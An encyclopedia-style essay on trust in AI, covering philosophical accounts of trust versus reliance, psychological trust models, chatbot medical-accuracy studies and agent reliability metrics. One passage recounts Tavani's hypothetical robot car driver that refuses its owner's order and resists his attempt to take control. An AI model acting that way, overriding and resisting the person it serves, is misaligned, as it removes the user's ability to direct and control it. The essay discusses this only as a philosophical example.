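# Trust in AI and the public's ability to check claims about it

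## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of AI claim

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to depend on AI systems when they would lose something if the systems failed. Psychologists study how that willingness arises, philosophers ask whether it is appropriate to trust a machine, and engineers and lawmakers try to specify what a system must be like to deserve trust. The word's meaning varies between these fields. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that a person who says she trusts an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that it is in some way sincere, or only that she uses it.

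Suppose a patient who takes verapamil for high blood pressure needs the antiviral Paxlovid and asks a chatbot whether the two medicines interact. Pharmacy researchers at Long Island University put this question to OpenAI's ChatGPT in a test that became public in 2023. According to the medical reference service epocrates, ChatGPT answered that the combination had no adverse effects, although it can cause a significant drop in blood pressure. The test used 39 questions that patients had sent to the university's drug information service, and MedCity News (2023) reported that only about a quarter of ChatGPT's answers were satisfactory when compared with pharmacists' answers.

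Chatbots have improved since. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, from June 2026, compared answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini about 20 cancer drugs with expert fact sheets and found mean accuracies of 92.7 and 97.6 per cent. But the patient deciding whether to take her tablets has one answer about one pair of drugs, and she can't tell from these averages whether that answer is correct.

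### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that you might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Similarly, a patient may trust a chatbot to name dangerous interactions between her medicines without trusting it with her tax return. A few philosophers think the two-part form, A trusts B, is more basic, since a baby trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. The three-part form is more useful for AI. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world in which respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI, which produces text or images on request. A patient who asks a general chatbot a medical question is dealing with both at once, so her opinion of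 "AI" is a poor guide to what she will do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* gives three conditions that trust usually has to meet. The person who trusts must accept some vulnerability, because she wouldn't need to trust anyone if success were guaranteed. Close monitoring reduces that vulnerability and, on many accounts, displaces trust. She must also count on the other party to be competent at the task and willing to do it. Our patient is vulnerable and is counting on the chatbot's competence. It is harder to say whether a chatbot can be willing, and even when the trusted party is a person, philosophers disagree about whether the motive behind the willingness matters.

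On most of these accounts, trust is more than reliance. The philosopher Richard Holton describes relying on something as planning on its happening, which a person can do while having doubts. A traveller who relies on an alarm clock to catch an early flight will be disappointed, perhaps furious, if it breaks in the night, but the clock has not betrayed him. If a friend had promised to wake him and then didn't bother, he would have reason to feel betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier held that this openness to betrayal separates trust from reliance.

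We can also rely on people without trusting them. The philosopher Katherine Hawley imagined a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work, so you get into the habit of eating the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no grievance on the day there is nothing left. Suppose instead that the two of you regularly eat together, and that yesterday you discussed today's menu. Now there is something like a commitment, and if you go hungry you can reasonably expect an apology. A company that sells a chatbot can make a commitment, but it is disputed whether the chatbot itself can.

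### Deserving trust and having grounds for it

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted, so people can trust a chatbot that does not deserve it or avoid one that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, where the other party really is trustworthy.

One patient has read several independent tests of a chatbot, all favourable, but does not know that the company has since replaced the model with a worse one. Her trust is justified by what she has read, but it is misplaced in the new model. Her brother chose his chatbot because he liked the name. It happens to be excellent, so his trust is well-grounded but not justified. Their neighbour asks a bad chatbot about her tablets and gets the right answer by luck. Her trust turned out well, but she had no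 evidence for it and the chatbot did not deserve it, so the next answer she gets may be wrong.

People know their own date of birth only because others told them. According to the encyclopedia, trusting such testimony gives knowledge only when the trust is justified. The neighbour's trust is not justified, so by that standard she correctly believes that her tablets are safe but does not know it.

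Philosophers disagree about how much of the evidence a person must hold herself for her trust to be justified. Internalists require that she have access to her reasons, such as a record of the other party's past conduct. Externalists require only that her trust came from a process that tends to get things right, whether or not she could describe it. This matters for AI because few patients will ever read a test report. An externalist could accept a patient's trust in a chatbot as justified if, say, competent examiners reliably kept bad chatbots away from her, even if she had never heard of the examiners. The usual objection is that someone who makes herself seriously vulnerable should be able to give a reason for it. But even an internalist could accept "experts have checked this" as a reason, provided the patient has grounds to believe it.

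### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Most psychological research on trust in AI goes back to a model of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The willingness comes from an expectation that the other will do something important to the person who trusts, and it does not depend on her being able to monitor or control them. Three judgements about the other party feed it:

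- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. A company may trust a gifted analyst with technical work and still not want him to make the first call to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. The authors' example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being obliged to and without reward.
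- **Integrity** is the impression that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone will not do: a manager devoted to profit at all costs has a principle and follows it, but most employees would not credit him with integrity.

Predictability does not amount to trust in this model either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, which is why nobody wants to bring him any. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) recounts how later researchers did add predictability to the list, reasoning that a steady record strengthens the other three judgements.

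People act on their trust when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. Our patient might take the chatbot's word on whether to have a painkiller with food but ring a pharmacist about a blood thinner, even though she trusts the chatbot equally both times. She then revises her judgement of the chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity based on the outcome. This works badly for drug interactions, because if she takes both tablets and feels fine, she cannot tell whether the answer was correct or was wrong and happened to do her no harm.

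Mayer and colleagues offered propositions for others to test and warned that these might not hold outside organisations. They also confined trust to parties whom the truster sees as acting by choice, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not, in their sense, trust the weather. People seem to place AI among the parties that act by choice. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to speak of trusting "the AI" and unnatural to speak of trusting the moon.

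The distinction between trust and trusting behaviour has held up well. Some people say they trust a system but never use it. In another preprint that Everett and colleagues describe, participants from several cultures said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but they revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. Toreini and colleagues add that people may use an AI service they do not fully trust because they see no alternative. Figures on how many people use chatbots are therefore weak evidence of how many trust them.

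### What the three factors become in a machine

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, adapted the three factors so that none requires a machine to have feelings. Ability becomes what the underlying model can do, including whether it performs equally well for different groups of people and still performs well on unfamiliar data. Benevolence becomes *intention benevolence*, the purpose people made the system for. Integrity becomes *process integrity*, how well the system's way of working suits the user's goal, including whether its logic is sound and it aims at the right target.

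They use the example of an imaginary app, HealthChecker, which suggests a diagnosis from a list of symptoms and sends it to the patient's doctor for verification. The app's ability means how good its diagnoses are, for whom and under what conditions. Its intention benevolence covers what its creators meant it to be used for and whether they set out to protect the patient's data. Its process integrity concerns how it arrives at a diagnosis. The doctor can judge much of the app's ability from her own training. The patient, who is an expert in neither medicine nor AI, has far less basis for judgment.

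Users encounter these properties only indirectly, through what Liao and Sundar call trustworthiness cues, such as the answer itself, an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate or the look of the page. These cues can mislead users even when nobody intends them to. Several experiments have found that people trust a system too much when it supplies explanations, and Liao and Sundar suggest that users take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. They call a cue "warranted" if the creator uses it truthfully, it relates to a real property of the model, and it leads the intended users to about as much trust as that property merits. They also distinguish trust in the model from trust in the company behind it, though users may find it hard to separate the two.

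In the 1995 model, ability, benevolence and integrity are a trusting person's impressions, while Liao and Sundar use the same words for properties of the system and of the work that went into it. Everett and colleagues call the properties *actual trustworthiness* and the impressions *perceived trustworthiness*. Engineers can improve actual trustworthiness but can only indirectly influence perceived trustworthiness, which people judge quickly and from little evidence. More trust is therefore not always better. Everett and colleagues point to harm from excessive trust in AI for financial decisions and for telling enemy combatants from civilians, and they argue that people should trust a system in proportion to what it deserves.

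### An AI's answers and claims about AI

Ability is the only one of the three factors that a patient can judge at all from what a chatbot writes. The patient has to rely on what other people say about its purpose and inner workings. We therefore need to distinguish between an AI's answers and claims about AI. *An AI's answers* are the statements a system makes to its users, such as "these two medicines do not interact". *Claims about AI* are statements that developers and others make about what a system can do, how safe it is and how it was built.

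Anyone with the right knowledge can check an AI's answer, since the text is there to read. A pharmacist can look up the two drugs, and the patient can read the leaflet in the box. Researchers can check many answers at once. *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) judged chatbots' answers to 11 common questions about blood thinners against responses that cardiologists had helped to write. To check a claim about AI, however, an outsider may need the model itself, its training data or the company's test records, and the company usually decides who sees those.

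*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026), a study from a hospital in Bursa, Türkiye, shows how different the two tasks can be. In September 2025 the team submitted the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients to OpenAI's GPT-5 and compared its answers with those of UpToDate, a reference service with an interaction checker. The two systems agreed on the severity class for 55 of the 84 patients in the main comparison. That figure needs some caution because the published counts conflict. The paper reports that UpToDate found at least one serious interaction for all 84 patients, yet it gives the median number of UpToDate interactions across the 101 patients as zero. Readers can spot this conflict because the counts are in print. But the team could not establish which model they had tested, or verify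 that it had stayed the same for the two weeks of the test, because they knew only the product name and had no access to the exact internal version or to any changes OpenAI might have made to it.

Success with one kind of claim does not carry over to the other. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment with leading chatbots of late 2024, whose medical knowledge was so accurate that it would have been hard to improve. The claim that they knew medicine was therefore sound, but people who used them identified the medical problem only about 35 per cent of the time, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who used Google. Users tended to give the chatbots information in pieces, and some ignored a correct diagnosis.

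Some statements have features of both kinds. Gemini's 97.6 per cent is a claim about AI, but outsiders calculated it by checking many answers, and it holds for the version they tested. A chatbot's assurance to a patient that it follows current medical guidelines is an answer, but checking it requires the same access as checking a company's claim.

Access to the evidence does not help if the claim is too vague. Nobody can refute "clinically reliable". Even "accurate" needs a definition, because an answer can omit a dangerous drug interaction without containing a false sentence. *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld, 2025) reports that Copilot's answers about 50 common medicines averaged 88.7 per cent for accuracy but 76.7 per cent for completeness. A *checkable claim* is precise enough, and comes with enough access to the evidence,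 for someone other than its maker to discover if it is false. "This version flags 95 per cent of the forbidden drug combinations on a published list" would be checkable if outsiders could run that version on that list.

Very few patients will do this themselves, so it matters a great deal whether someone else can. One question is whether claims about AI must be open to outside checking before the public's trust is justified. Another is whether people actually trust AI more when such claims can be checked. The answers could differ, because people might ignore checks that would give them excellent grounds for trust, or be reassured by a certificate that nobody has examined.

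## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Both questions assume that a person can trust a chatbot, which several philosophers deny. In 2019 an expert group working for the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". A member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", as *Keep Trusting* recounts. Freiman (2022) notes in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* that the phrase is now widely used even though several ethicists argue against it.

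These critics would object even to trusting a chatbot that never made a mistake. They accept that our patient can rely on its answer about her tablets, but deny that her reliance could ever be well-placed trust. Whether they are right depends on what trust adds to reliance.

### What trust might add

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) separates trust from reliance using the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears a lawsuit. The women know his motive. They can rely on decent treatment and would be disappointed if it stopped, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him. Another employer might treat his staff equally well out of respect. The two men's past conduct would be the same, but their staff would have reason to expect them to act differently if the law changed or complaints became hard to prove. Many philosophers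 conclude that trust concerns a person's reasons as well as his conduct.

Annette Baier thought the right reason was goodwill towards the person who trusts. Habit and fear do not count, so the employer does not qualify. Karen Jones added that the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. To meet both conditions, an AI would have to care about the patient and respond to the fact that she depends on its answer. Ryan accepts that engineers could program a system to act as though it had such motives, but he argues that nothing would matter to it, since it feels neither satisfaction nor suffering. A chatbot can easily produce the sentence "I want you to be safe", so the sentence is poor evidence of concern. Whether present systems have anything that works like a motive is a separate question. Even if they do, they meet Jones's condition only if the user's dependence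 is part of what moves them.

The political scientist Russell Hardin gave a less warm account of trust, in which I trust you when I believe that your interests include mine, so that you take my interests into account because they are mine. You might do this because you value our relationship and want it to continue, as a shopkeeper looks after a regular customer. In a passage quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020), Hardin says that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were built to discover and serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily. Presumably this is because the automaton has no interests of its own that could include his. The company that sells it does have interests, so the company could meet Hardin's condition even if the automaton cannot.

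A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her, which is a problem for accounts that define trust as reliance on goodwill. On Richard Holton's account, a person who trusts someone relies on him and also takes a *participant stance* towards him, which means that she treats him as someone who can wrong her. She is ready to resent him if he lets her down and to feel grateful if he doesn't. The trickster doesn't take this stance towards his victim, so he doesn't count as trusting her.

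People can take this stance towards a chatbot, at least for a moment, as they do when they swear at a printer. It is harder to say whether the stance is appropriate. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot driver. His wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to go through a red light. The robot refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani would feel let down, but as Ryan reports, he admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the software left the robot no freedom to do otherwise.

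Today's language models learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so their makers cannot always predict what they will do. This unpredictability does not obviously make them something we can trust rather than only rely on, because dice are unpredictable too and people don't feel lasting resentment toward them.

Katherine Hawley's account doesn't depend on motives or resentment. To trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. To distrust her is to hold the same belief without relying on her. Neither attitude makes sense where there is no commitment, which is why the person who ate a colleague's leftovers had no grievance when they ran out. On Hawley's account, it doesn't matter why people keep their commitments. The employer is committed, at least in law, to treating his staff fairly, so it seems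 the women could trust him. Anyone who thinks that conclusion is wrong has a reason to prefer Baier's or Hardin's account.

Hawley's account of trust is the easiest of the four to apply to machines. An AI does not make promises, but Hawley allows that people take on some commitments indirectly, by entering a role. One could argue that a system built to find tumours similarly has a commitment to find them.

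### Ryan's argument

Ryan sorts accounts of trust into three groups. *Affective* accounts, such as Baier's, require the trusted party to act from goodwill. *Normative* accounts require it to act on what it ought to do and to be a proper target of blame if it fails. On the *rational* account motives are irrelevant, and trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that he will do what you need. The argument then runs as follows:

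1. All three accounts require the person who trusts to have confidence in the other party, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. People can meet these conditions with AI, for instance when they get into a self-driving car.
2. Affective accounts also require goodwill. AI has no feelings, so the fact that someone depends on it cannot move it.
3. Normative accounts also require a party that can bear moral responsibility. AI cannot do so.
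4. AI therefore meets only the rational account.
5. The rational account describes reliance and not trust.
6. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.

Ryan's argument depends on the claim that the rational account describes reliance rather than trust, since AI would otherwise qualify for trust on one of the three accounts. He supports the claim with the example of the employer, whose staff would have to trust him based on his record if the rational account were correct. He also borrows two observations from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. The first is that people sometimes trust those who have let them down before, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. The second is that competent people who see the same evidence should reach similar judgements about reliability, yet we do not expect them all to place their trust in the same way.

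O'Neill's observations show that trust and prediction do not always go together, but not that an attitude based on prediction is never trust. A defender of the rational account could say that the women trust their employer only about how he will behave at work, and would understandably like to trust him about more than that. The intuition supporting Ryan's view is strong, but it is about how to use the word "trust".

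Ryan's conclusion is also limited to whether AI could deserve trust, because his premises concern what AI is like and not whether people trust it. He accepts that people speak of trusting AI, and he calls this misplaced trust. His view is compatible with the psychological research on ability, benevolence and integrity, because that research measures an attitude. A patient who wrongly believes that a chatbot wishes her well may still be willing to make herself vulnerable to it.

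Ryan wrote in 2020 about narrow AI, which performs a limited range of tasks, and he set general AI aside as speculative. Current chatbots can do far more than the systems he had in mind, but this does not answer his objections, which concern feeling and responsibility.

### What patients might lose

Hatherley reaches the same conclusion for medicine and uses two examples to distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine in the morning and return at seven in the evening every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again so that he can burgle the house. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and his GP, Dr Smith, has supported him through it for 15 years. When his pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on.

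Unlike a medical AI, Dr Smith has a motive to act in Brendan's interest, and she took on an obligation to him when she accepted him as a patient. If she failed him badly, he could blame her. Hatherley says that if an AI misdiagnosed someone who then died, it would be misguided to blame the AI, and people would look instead to its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. He thinks we can rely on an AI, as we rely on the sun to rise, but can't trust it.

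This matters little while AI remains a tool like the stethoscope, because patients trust the doctor who uses it. Hatherley worries about systems that outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments. A doctor who knows that a system is more accurate than she is ought to defer to it. Patients would then depend on the system's judgement, and the doctor would have less authority of her own for them to trust. He thinks this would be a loss in itself. It could also do practical harm, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and keep to a treatment.

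Deferring to an AI would not necessarily make patients trust their doctors less. Doctors already defer to laboratory tests, and patients still trust doctors to order the right test, notice when a result makes no sense and explain what it means. A doctor who works with a very accurate AI could keep those duties. Hatherley also leaves aside trust in institutions. A patient's trust in a hospital might survive or even grow if the hospital chose its AI systems well. Some patients would probably accept a shallower relationship with their doctor in exchange for a better diagnosis.

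### Obligations without feelings

Other philosophers reply that this line of argument uses a test designed for people to judge machines. We often trust others without knowing much about their psychology. A passenger in a self-driving car would want to know whether it brakes in time, and she would not conclude that it was untrustworthy if she learned that it had no goodwill towards her.

In their view, applying Hawley's account by treating a system's design as its commitment does not work either. Suppose designers built a cancer-detection system without the ability to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It would work as designed, and so keep its commitments, but it would obviously be less trustworthy than a system that finds those tumours. Hawley also held that a person can be trustworthy by not taking on commitments. By that standard, a self-driving car that never committed to driving anyone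 anywhere would count as trustworthy.

They propose instead that being trustworthy at a task means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations regarding it. An AI's obligations come from its functions. Its *design function* is what its makers intended it to do. Its *etiological function* is the useful thing that AIs of its kind have done in the past and that helps explain why they still exist. Pumping blood is a heart's etiological function, and cutting is a knife's function in both senses. Where the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Cancer-detection systems exist because they find tumours, so one that misses ordinary tumours fails in its obligations even if it works exactly as designed.

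On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the situation. Official guidelines list many virtues, such as safety, fairness and explainability, and the account also offers a reason for including or excluding them. A system that scores loan applicants should explain its decisions, because rejected applicants need to know what to change. A diagnostic system may have less need to explain its decisions to patients, who might not understand the explanation.

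A company may warn users not to treat its general chatbot as a doctor. But if people keep using it partly because it answers medical questions well, then on this account answering such questions well could become one of its functions, and the warning would not remove the resulting obligation.

It is less clear whether this meets Ryan's challenge. He could point out that a knife has a function too, and that we call a good knife sharp or reliable, not trustworthy. The account also needs to specify whose benefit counts, because a commercial product may stay on the market by benefiting its seller. If a chatbot stays on the market because it keeps people talking, that may be one of its functions, and it could perform that function perfectly while serving its users badly.

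### Trust as not asking

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) explains that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes trust to be reliance combined with an *unquestioning attitude*. Someone with this attitude immediately accepts that a thing will do its job and tends to dismiss questions about whether she should accept it. Trust in this sense requires neither goodwill nor obligation, so a climber can trust her rope, and all of us can trust the ground under our feet.

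Nguyen's account distinguishes trust from reliance in a new way. A traveller who sets his alarm clock and sleeps soundly trusts it, while one who wakes every hour to check it merely relies on it. Similarly, the patient trusts her chatbot if she reads its answer and takes both tablets without another thought. The account describes what she is doing without implying that it is wise.

One objection is that a rope cannot betray anyone. Viehoff answers that broken trust between people often falls short of betrayal too. When a student he trusted to attend an online office hour doesn't turn up, he is only slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert may feel something much stronger. Viehoff suggests that both cases involve surprise at the sudden reversal of something taken for granted. But this seems to leave out the fact that the student, unlike the bow, owes someone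 an explanation.

Nguyen's account also differs from Baier's when applied to people. Philosophers often mention the citizens of Königsberg, who supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every day. On Baier's account they relied on him without trusting him, but on Nguyen's they trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear. A harder case for Nguyen's account is that a parent can trust a teenager with the car and still wonder whether they will be back on time.

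Viehoff does not think either concept of trust is better for every purpose. Accounts that reserve trust for agents explain much about cooperation, because people often live up to trust when they know someone has placed it in them. Nguyen's account explains how people extend their abilities by handing tasks to tools and other people, which they could hardly do if they kept checking on them.

It also makes sense of distrust. A person who distrusts a system either avoids it or feels she has to keep watching it while she uses it. If only agents could be trusted, then only agents could be distrusted, and someone uneasy about a chatbot could call it unreliable but could not, strictly speaking, say that she distrusted it. Viehoff thinks the critics of "trustworthy AI" have overlooked this problem. It matters in practice because a public that cannot distrust a technology has lost a useful way to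 object to it.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust" in which users rely on a technology and trust its supplier. Ryan holds much the same view. Someone who buys a lamp on eBay relies on the website to process the payment and trusts the company to act against fraud. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* gives a reason for directing trust this way, arguing that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable because the trusted party can respond to that trust. Institutions, and perhaps animals, can respond, but narrow AI cannot. On this view, we should trust those who can respond to our trust and whom we can hold responsible.

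Some philosophers want to include the system as well. Tavani and Jeff Buechner argue that people can trust a whole network of individuals, organisations and software. Their example is an airline passenger who gets poor service and resents the airline without resenting any particular member of staff. Ryan thinks the example counts against them, because if the passenger resents the airline but not its individual employees, there is little reason to think that her trust extends to its software.

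Philip Nickel takes an intermediate position on medical AI. In his view, a clinic trusts a diagnostic system itself when it gives the system discretion over something important and expects it to serve its proper purpose, but the designers are to blame if the system fails. Viehoff objects that trust and blame should have the same target. If you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed your phone, you were trusting the engineer.

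The idea of discretion seems to suit AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Someone who lets an agent book a trip leaves it many small decisions that she will never see. Donati, writing in 2025 about autonomous agents, rejects both dismissing trust in them as misplaced and applying accounts of "genuine" trust to them. She holds that dealing with such agents is morally more complex than relying on lifeless objects. This seems right about what is at stake, but having a great deal of discretion does not by itself make an agent responsible for how it uses that discretion.

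Duenser and Douglas point out that people may use a technology while distrusting the company that made it, perhaps because they trust the regulations the company has to follow. It can also be hard to say exactly what a company is trusted to do. No company can sensibly promise that its chatbot will get every answer right, but it can promise to test the chatbot on drug interactions, correct the errors it finds and tell users when it changes the model. A patient who trusts the company trusts it to do these things, and most of what she knows about them comes from the company's own claims.

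### What ordinary speech can settle

In the preprint mentioned earlier, Landes, Claessens and Everett found that participants were comfortable with talk of trusting an AI but not of trusting the moon. If trust in AI were as confused an idea as the critics suggest, one might expect people to find both odd. Everett and colleagues report that the participants also believed an AI can have good intentions. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the three researchers also wrote the review that cites it.

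Other findings suggest that people judge AI by more than its performance. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people strongly distrusted autonomous weapons, largely because they saw the weapons as less moral, even though they could be more efficient than human soldiers. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* notes that people's trust in an AI agent depends on why and how it acts, as well as on what it can do.

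These results count against the claim that "trust" always means "reliance" when people apply it to AI. People rely on the moon for the tides but do not say they trust it, so Hatherley's comparison with the sun does not match how people talk. The results also support the psychologists' decision to study trust in AI as a real attitude.

They cannot show that the attitude is appropriate. A sentence can sound natural and be false, and people who think that AI has good intentions may be mistaken. A natural sentence may also be a metaphor, as when a lecturer complains that her laptop loves to crash while she teaches. Ryan could accept the whole preprint as evidence that misplaced trust is common.

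The answer may also depend on whose usage of "trust" counts. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025) point out in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* that the word does not always translate easily. Translators use *gbekele* for trust in Yoruba, where it means dependability, and *tshepa* in Tswana, where it means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. A Yoruba speaker could probably use *gbekele* of a chatbot without suggesting anything about its motives, while using *tshepa* seems to raise the question of responsibility immediately.

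Amugongo and colleagues summarise another account of trust, from African philosophy, in which trust runs in both directions and the trusted party becomes as vulnerable as the person who trusts. The person who trusts need not be certain of the other's abilities, as long as she believes that the other will act in her interest and try to meet her expectations. A chatbot would do badly by this standard, however accurate it was. The team surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries with a professional or educational interest in AI. Many described trust in familiar terms, such as reliability, but gave those terms a relational meaning. Most had links to workshops on trust and AI, so the survey does not represent African opinion generally, but it shows that even specialists mean different things by "trust".

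### Who answers for mistakes

Ryan's main practical concern is that calling an AI trustworthy makes it seem responsible for what it does, which would suit the companies that make it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over the actions of machines that learn to take responsibility for them. Ryan replies that companies have always had to answer for the products they sell, including those that act in unexpected ways. He thinks it would be an advantage if this made companies more cautious about what they release.

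People seem to feel less responsible when a machine is involved. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated drone strike in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI helped them. In simulated flight tasks, participants made more errors with AI recommendations than without them, and the reviewers suggest that participants felt less accountable. But these experiments tested the effect of AI assistance, not the effect of calling AI "trustworthy". Viehoff cites research suggesting that people willing to assess AI in terms of trust are no more likely than others to regard it as fully morally responsible.

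Still, the word could mislead in subtler ways, because people tend to carry over parts of a familiar word's usual meaning when they meet it in an unfamiliar use. Viehoff describes how people might call an AI trustworthy, meaning only that it works, and then expect it to show the concern a trustworthy person would. He doubts that this is common, but neither he nor the critics have much evidence either way.

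Another complaint is that the word "trust" has become too vague to be useful. Duenser and Douglas report the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt's view that discussions of AI ethics have turned it into a buzzword for anything good. Critics of the European guidelines add that companies and governments can use the label "trustworthy" to appear responsible while avoiding firm commitments. This could happen even if Ryan were wrong and machines could be trustworthy, because the label would still let people leave out specifics.

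Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and ask whether the organisations behind it are trustworthy. His proposal helpfully makes people say whether they mean that the system is reliable or that the organisation is trustworthy. But changing the term without asking about the organisations would be a mistake. A chatbot that always recommended its sponsor's tablets would be reliable in a sense, but patients would have good reason to complain.

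The two sides disagree less about where such complaints should go. Ryan wants those who develop and deploy AI to answer for it, and Duenser and Douglas say that a system may cause a harm while its developers remain ethically responsible. Nickel, who thinks that people can trust the system itself, also blames its designers when it fails. Nobody in this debate would direct the patient's complaint to the chatbot. But one company may have trained the model and another built the app, and a clinic may have recommended it to her. None of these accounts of trust determines how to divide the blame among them.

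## Reliability: how often a system is right, and whether anyone can tell when

Nobody in that debate thinks people should trust a chatbot that is usually wrong. Reliability is how consistently a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. Researchers usually report it as the percentage of test tasks the system got right. Our patient can't learn from that percentage how well the system answers questions like hers, or how to recognise a wrong answer.

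### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a chatbot answers 95 per cent of questions about medicines correctly. Nine-tenths of the questions concern common drugs, and it gets 99 per cent of those right but only 59 per cent of the rest (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95). Someone who asks about an unusual pair of drugs sees the same 95 per cent figure as someone who asks about ibuprofen, but if her question has a yes-or-no answer, the chatbot is only slightly more likely to be right than a random guess.

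Scores on real benchmarks also vary by task. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, that OpenAI built from errands its users wanted help with. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 90.4 per cent on planning meals for a parent with newly diagnosed diabetes and 98 per cent on managing flood volunteers. Its overall score was 80 per cent, so it must have done considerably worse on some other errands.

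Averages can also mislead people about long tasks. Suppose an AI agent books a trip in 20 steps and gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. To book 95 per cent of trips without a mistake, it would have to get each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests.

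Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ in how useful they are. A steady agent that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two is 80 per cent accurate, and so is an erratic agent that completes each of the ten tasks four times in five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.36. A user can learn which two tasks not to give the steady agent, but can't avoid the erratic agent's failures this way.

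Consistency is one of four properties that Rabanser and colleagues take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness means performance holds up when conditions change slightly, for example when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means the system's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. Safety, in their narrow sense, is about how often the system breaks its constraints and how much harm results. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that testers should examine everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result.

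### Understanding the system or testing it

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, compare two ways of justifying reliance on an AI. One is *transparency*, or understanding how the system reaches its outputs. The other is *computational reliabilism*, which looks for evidence that the process yields correct results, even if nobody can follow it in detail. Durán helped develop computational reliabilism, though the survey gives objections to both approaches.

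One example of transparency is the case of Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam whom a program classified as having a low income. This was surprising, because he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 were in that class. A technique that measures how much each input influences the output showed that his marital status, relationship and education mattered most, not his country of origin, which one might have suspected. Transparency can therefore help people find discrimination in an individual decision, or rule out a suspected source of it, which a good average score cannot do.

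Explaining how a system reached its output has two main weaknesses as a way to tell whether the output is right. First, nobody can survey the full state of a large neural network, so researchers often use a simpler program to explain what the network did. That program may itself be wrong, or biased towards the company that supplied it, and checking it with another program raises the same doubt again. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress. Second, an explanation can be accurate while the output is wrong. A doctor may learn that a system classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was large and asymmetrical, and still not know whether it is melanoma.

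The regress seems less serious when people can test the explanation. If marital status drove the decision about Mr X, changing that entry should tend to change the result. But someone who accepts the explanation because it passed such a test is relying partly on the kind of evidence computational reliabilism recommends.

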